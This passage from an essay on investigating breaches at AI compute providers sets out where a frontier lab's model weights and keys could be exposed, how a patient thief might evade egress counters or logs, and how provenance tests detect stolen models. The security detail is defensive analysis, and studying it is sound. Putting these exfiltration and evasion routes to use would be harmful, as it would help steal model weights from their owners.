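- restrict direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff;
- limit who inside the company can see the findings;
- refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police.

They also found that law firms increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. A company can then announce that an outside firm found no evidence of theft, while only a small group can learn what the firm examined. Even the company's own engineers may not know which logs were missing.

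Interviews are a good way to discover such practices, because the documents are deliberately kept secret. But interviews can't establish how common each practice is, or how many investigations would have reached a different conclusion with a written report. The finding about final reports is still credible, because lawyers have little reason to invent a practice that makes them look bad, and investigators subject to it described it too.

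A court decision helps explain the lawyers' caution. After a breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had Mandiant write a report under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should show such reports to as few people as possible.

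Companies have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding lawsuits. A detailed account of the findings can show the intruder what investigators missed. Logs contain personal information about staff and customers. Police may want time to watch the intruder, and governments sometimes have a similar interest. The US Justice Department, for example, allowed F5 to delay its public announcement. Early findings are often wrong, as the two Fireworks bulletins illustrate, and a draft that raises a frightening possibility can do harm even if investigators later rule it out.

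Most of these reasons justify delaying a report, redacting parts of it or showing it only to someone who will keep it confidential, but they don't justify having no report. Two weeks after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face published times to the minute and named the weaknesses in its own systems. Schwarcz and his colleagues suggest that the law protect breach investigators' work whether or not a lawyer hired them, and in return require companies to disclose specific forensic evidence. That seems better than the present arrangement, which rewards a company for hiring a lawyer first and writing down as little as it can.

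### Penalties for playing down a breach

But regulators can punish companies that publicly disclose less than they know. In October 2024 the SEC announced such penalties against four companies that hackers had breached through Orion, SolarWinds' widely used network management product. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
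| Unisys | $4 million | It described its risks from cyberattacks as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions in which gigabytes of data had left |
| Avaya | $1 million | It reported access to a "limited number" of emails, although it knew that the hackers had also accessed at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It knew of the intrusion but described the risk in generic terms |
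| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of code the hackers had taken or how many encrypted credentials they had accessed |

Avaya's wording is the most instructive for readers of breach notices. Its statement about emails could have been accurate and still have misled investors, because it left out the files. The word "limited" is also common in such notices, including those of Fireworks and Anthropic, and readers can't check it unless the company gives a number.

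Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, arguing that the agency was second-guessing the companies and penalising them for omitting details that investors didn't need. They had a point about the effect of such rules. A company that fears a penalty for every omission may bury the important facts in technical detail, and readers of breach notices already have trouble finding them. The objection is weaker for Unisys, since investors would surely want to know whether a risk had already become real.

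The penalties were small. Unisys paid about 0.2% of its roughly $2 billion annual revenue. The SEC's reporting rules apply mainly to publicly traded companies, so a privately owned lab could avoid most of them.

These cases also depended on what the companies knew. The SEC could compare Avaya's public statement with the 145 files because someone at Avaya had counted them. If a company never kept the logs, or its lawyers told the investigators not to write anything down, a regulator has much less to compare with the company's public statements.

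## The evidence a frontier lab would need after a provider breach

Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary lab, gets a call from the provider that runs its model. Intruders had administrative access to the provider's systems for 200 days, from 1 March to 16 September. The provider keeps logs for only 90 days, so none survive from before 19 June. Larkfield's weights take up 1 terabyte. Its government wants to know whether someone now has a copy. All the numbers here are invented.

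### Where the weights and their keys could be exposed

Someone with a provider's administrative powers might get at the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, in at least six places:

- the stored files that machines load when they start up;
- backups and disk snapshots, some of which the provider makes automatically;
- the memory of the machines that run the model;
- the service that releases decryption keys;
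- the tools that the provider's staff use to monitor and repair machines;
- the accounts of neighbouring customers, which could serve as a way in or as somewhere to hide a copy.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tested several of these routes. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes what the firm found on 32 clusters, or groups of linked machines, at 25 providers between April and July. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The testers looked only for flaws and misconfigurations that were already public, some for more than three years.

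The worst case was a provider whose customers shared the software that controls a cluster, much of it over two years out of date. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that let one customer run programs on another's machines, and they demonstrated it between two accounts of their own. A company that serves open models to the public also used that system.

Staff tools were another weak point. One provider gave each customer a dashboard that showed only that customer's machines, but the key behind the dashboard could retrieve logs and measurements for every customer, including a national intelligence agency. The measurements included how much data each directory held, which would help a thief find a terabyte of weights. Nanos and colleagues also describe a cluster where a single provider key gave full control of every machine without a password.

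Other findings were less alarming. At several providers, the testers used a flaw known since 2025 to escape from a container, a lightweight partition that separates one program from others on the same machine. They gained full control of the virtual machine around the container but didn't try to escape from it, so the virtual machine may still have been a working barrier.

The testers' most troubling finding for an investigator may be that, on at least one server, a customer could reach the small computer built into the network card. Many AI servers have such a card, which runs its own operating system, and providers use it to run firewalls and keep customers' traffic apart. Wiping the server does not wipe the card, so any tampering would remain for the next customer. An intruder who controlled the card might also be able to send out data without the card counting it, so Larkfield should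 not rely on traffic counts produced there.

These tests show that the routes exist, but not how common they are, because the published findings don't say how many of the 25 providers had each flaw. That also makes the "most" in the title hard to check. Nobody copied any weights, and the providers have since fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that they did. In *ClusterMAX 3.0*, the full ratings that followed, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) quote a neocloud customer who shares their low opinion of neocloud security. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI lab, wrote that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity".

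Frontier labs are also more careful than the average customer. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare metal (whole physical machines with no other customers on them) and generally limit the provider's operators to read-only access. These precautions remove much of the danger from containers and other customers. They would help Larkfield less, because its intruders already had the administrative powers that SemiAnalysis's testers had to gain.

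### Seven questions about each copy

Larkfield would have to answer the following questions for every copy of its weights.

| Question | Evidence | Who holds it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was every copy known? | A dated list of copies, checked against a search of all storage | Larkfield; the provider for backups and snapshots | A forgotten copy, or one at the provider's own supplier |
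| Could the intruder reach it? | Permissions and network settings as they stood on each day | Mostly the provider | Only today's settings survive; a staff key opens every machine |
| Could the intruder decrypt it? | A record of every key release | Larkfield, if it runs the key server | An unencrypted copy; a forged attestation; weights copied from memory |
| Was it read? | Logs of file reads, snapshots and cloned machines | The provider; Larkfield, if it exported them | Control of the software that writes the logs; use of a legitimate account |
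| Did it leave? | Counts of outgoing data, or an egress limit | Whoever runs the equipment at the boundary | A slow transfer; a copy left in a neighbour's account; a disk carried out of the building |
| Do the records cover the whole period? | Each log's first and last entries; planted test events; fingerprints held by an outsider | Larkfield and its auditor | A break-in earlier than anyone knows; a log that silently stopped |
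| Who confirmed this? | A written report listing the records examined and their gaps | Outside investigators | They saw only extracts, or answered a narrower question |

To steal a working model, a thief has to reach a copy, read it, decrypt it if necessary and get it out. For each copy, Larkfield therefore only needs good evidence that one of these steps didn't happen. If only Larkfield's approved machines ever received the key to a backup, for example, it hardly matters who downloaded the backup. But an unknown copy, a gap in the dates covered or a careless review can undermine all of these findings.

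The list of copies is the hardest to get right because it has to include copies that Larkfield never made. Fireworks kept development machines at an outside cloud provider. A person familiar with the breach there told Bloomberg that it exposed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal. A customer's list that covered only Fireworks' own systems would have missed those files.

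A provider's promise not to keep data does not replace a search. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report that the security company Dragos found several AI providers keeping data despite promising not to. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, removed 125 services that had made this promise.

Larkfield needs the provider's settings from the time of the intrusion to establish what the intruder could reach. A breached provider usually starts changing passwords, permissions and firewall rules within hours, so by the time a customer asks, the current settings may look safer than those in place during the intrusion. Larkfield should ask for saved copies of the old settings in its first phone call.

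The lab should also ask how the provider knows that the intrusion began on 1 March, when no logs survive from before 19 June. The evidence may be a backup from 1 March that contains the intruder's program. That would show only that the intruder was inside by then, and the intrusion may have begun earlier.

Outside confirmation is stronger evidence if the reviewer is free to publish findings the provider dislikes. After an earlier round of tests, a provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a finding because it could harm the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected one date. An investigator paid by the provider might have found it harder to refuse.

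### Three versions of the case

Suppose Larkfield's investigators start with a 10% probability of theft. In the first version, they have only the provider's logs, which cover 90 of the 200 days, or 45%. If the logs would have recorded 80% of thefts during those 90 days, the probability of detecting a theft is 36%. The investigators find nothing suspicious, so the probability of theft falls to 6.6%, by the same formula used for the 300-day intrusion.

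Even that may be too optimistic, because the intruders were administrators and could have edited the logs. If the logs had only a 40% chance of keeping a readable record, the answer would be 8.4%.

In the second version, Larkfield also has its own outbound counters, installed before the breach on the lines leaving its rented machines and main storage. It kept daily totals of the data sent for all 200 days, and the provider's administrators had no access to the counters. If the counters would miss 10% of thefts, independently of the logs, the probability falls to 0.7%.

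A patient thief would be among the 10% that the counters miss. Sending 1 terabyte over 200 days takes less than half a megabit per second, or 5 gigabytes a day. If Larkfield's service normally sends out 100 megabits per second, or about 1,080 gigabytes a day, Larkfield would have trouble seeing the extra 5 gigabytes in its daily totals. Against a spy, it might do better to assume that the counters miss far more than 10%.

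In the third version, Larkfield had also encrypted its weights and kept the keys on its own server. The server's complete records show that it released keys only to approved machines. If these records would also miss 10% of thefts, independently of the other evidence, for instance because someone forged an attestation, the probability of theft falls to 0.07%, or about one in 1,400.

But if one theft in twenty would take a route that none of these records covers, the probability rises to 0.6%, almost what it was before Larkfield added the key records. For example, a researcher might have left an unencrypted copy in an old training account that neither the counters nor the 90 days of logs cover.

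| Evidence, with no sign of theft | Thefts it would miss | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | 64% | 6.6% | 39% |
| Logs and counters | 6.4% | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| Logs, counters and key records | 0.64% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| The same, with 5% of thefts taking an uncovered route | 5.6% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for a real lab, so Larkfield should not publish "0.6%" as a finding. The pattern is more dependable than the numbers. Two records that the intruder could not tamper with lower the probability far more than the provider's logs do, because they cover all 200 days. Once those records are in place, the uncovered route accounts for nearly 90% of the thefts that Larkfield would miss. Making all three records perfect would lower the probability only from 0.62% to 0.55%, whereas cutting the uncovered share from 5% to 1% would lower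 it to 0.18%. Spending a week looking for forgotten copies would therefore be more useful than adding a fourth kind of log.

The calculation also treats every record as equally good at catching every theft. But a thief who copied a backup from elsewhere in the provider's storage would bypass Larkfield's counters, and one who copied decrypted weights from a running machine would bypass the key records. A lab should estimate a separate probability for each route.

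### Waiting for the weights to turn up

Larkfield might hope to learn later whether its weights were stolen. A model suspiciously similar to its own could come onto the market, or an intelligence agency could hear of the theft.

A rival model with similar abilities would be weak evidence that weights were stolen, because a company can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, without access to the weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

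Researchers have developed better ways to tell whether one model descends from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving both models a varied set of prompts and checking whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. This works because further training usually changes a model only slightly.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes instead. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, its method selects 40 to which the original model consistently and confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. It then asks the suspect model each question several times, with the answer options in different orders, and counts how often the suspect makes the same mistake. In one example, a descendant of the original matched its wrong answers on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched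 them on 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma caught 87.8% of related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under the same conditions, none of four earlier methods, including the 2025 one, caught more than about 19%. The earlier methods did badly partly because many suspect models received their questions in a chat format that the originals had not used. When all the models received plain prompts, the best earlier method caught 82%, against 90% for Stemma. A thief might therefore defeat some of these tests unintentionally, by putting the stolen model behind an ordinary chat service.

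Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem for a lab that checks every new model. If Larkfield tested 1,000 models, 10 of which descended from its own, it could expect about nine correct matches and ten false ones. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a match as the sole basis for an accusation. They tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in Larkfield's, and did not test the method against a thief who knew about it and retrained the model to answer such questions differently. They also count some distilled models as related, so a match alone would not show that anyone had copied files.

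A third method gives stronger statistical evidence, but the lab has to prepare for it. Models best memorize the examples that come last in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether the suspect model has better memorized the examples that came later in the original's training. If the owner shuffled those examples at random, an unrelated model could match their order only by chance, and the owner can calculate the exact probability of a match that close. In tests on more than 40 further-trained models, that probability was around one in 100 million or lower for all but six. Larkfield could use this method only if it had kept a record of its training order.

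These methods work only if someone can query a suspect model. A government that stole the weights for its own hackers or weapons researchers would have no reason to give the public access to its copy.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes see what the public can't, but they may not notice a secret theft of weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed which models each company had targeted, and CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The advisory is good evidence that American agencies watch these companies closely, but much weaker evidence that they would detect such a theft. Distillation requires an enormous number of requests to the labs' own services,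 which the labs can record and pass on, whereas someone running stolen weights on a private network sends the lab no requests.

The arithmetic used for logs also applies to the absence of any sign of theft, but the result depends on any thief's plans, which Larkfield can't know in advance. Suppose Larkfield has only the provider's logs and puts the probability of theft at 6.6%. If a thief wanted to sell the model openly, there might be an 80% chance of some sign within a year, and a year without one would lower the probability to 1.4%. If the thief meant to keep the model private, the chance of a sign might be 5%, and a year without one would lower the probability only to 6.3%.

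Larkfield should still watch for suspect models, because a positive result could be very informative and testing takes little time. With the smaller models, Stemma took less than five minutes to select questions and 38 seconds to test a suspect. If police or an intelligence agency ever recovered files from the intruder's machines, Larkfield could compare them directly with its weights and would not need a statistical test.

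### What Larkfield could truthfully say

Larkfield's public statement should depend on which records it has. The wording below assumes that none of them contains a sign of theft.

| Evidence | Wording it would justify |
|---|---|
| The provider's warning and no useful logs | "Intruders could have reached our weights at any time from 1 March to 16 September. Theft cannot be excluded." |
| Provider logs for the last 90 days | "We found no sign of theft in logs from 19 June to 16 September. No logs survive from the 110 days before that, and theft cannot be excluded." |
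| Logs, and Larkfield's own counters for all 200 days | "Theft of the full weights from our rented machines or main storage between 1 March and 16 September is unlikely. We cannot rule out a very slow transfer." |
| Logs, counters and complete key records, all tested during the period and confirmed by outside investigators | "Theft of usable weights from our main storage is excluded for 1 March to 16 September. Theft from the memory of running machines is unlikely. We searched for other copies and found none, but cannot exclude one we do not know of." |

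The last statement is longer than most companies would like, but each limit in it matters. A lab that writes only "our weights were not taken" is also claiming that nobody took them by a route it never thought of, which in this example makes its claim roughly nine times as likely to be wrong. By naming the routes and dates, Larkfield can use the word "excluded" where its evidence is strongest without applying it to the rest.

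Larkfield should define "excluded", since the word still doesn't mean impossible. It might call a route excluded only if its investigators put the chance of an undetected theft by that route below one in 1,000, using inputs they disclose at least to the government. It would also have to withdraw that label if someone later found a flaw in the hardware that produced its attestations.

Fireworks gave this kind of detail in its November update, as 杨 summarises it. The company named the services for which it had no evidence of leaked requests or answers. It said it had seen no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October, and warned that the investigation might still find more. Customers could therefore tell which services and dates to ask about. Fireworks also named the outside firm that investigated with it, Palo Alto Networks. To decide how much to trust the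 word "excluded", Larkfield's government would need to know who had investigated, how far back the logs went and which logs the investigators had examined.
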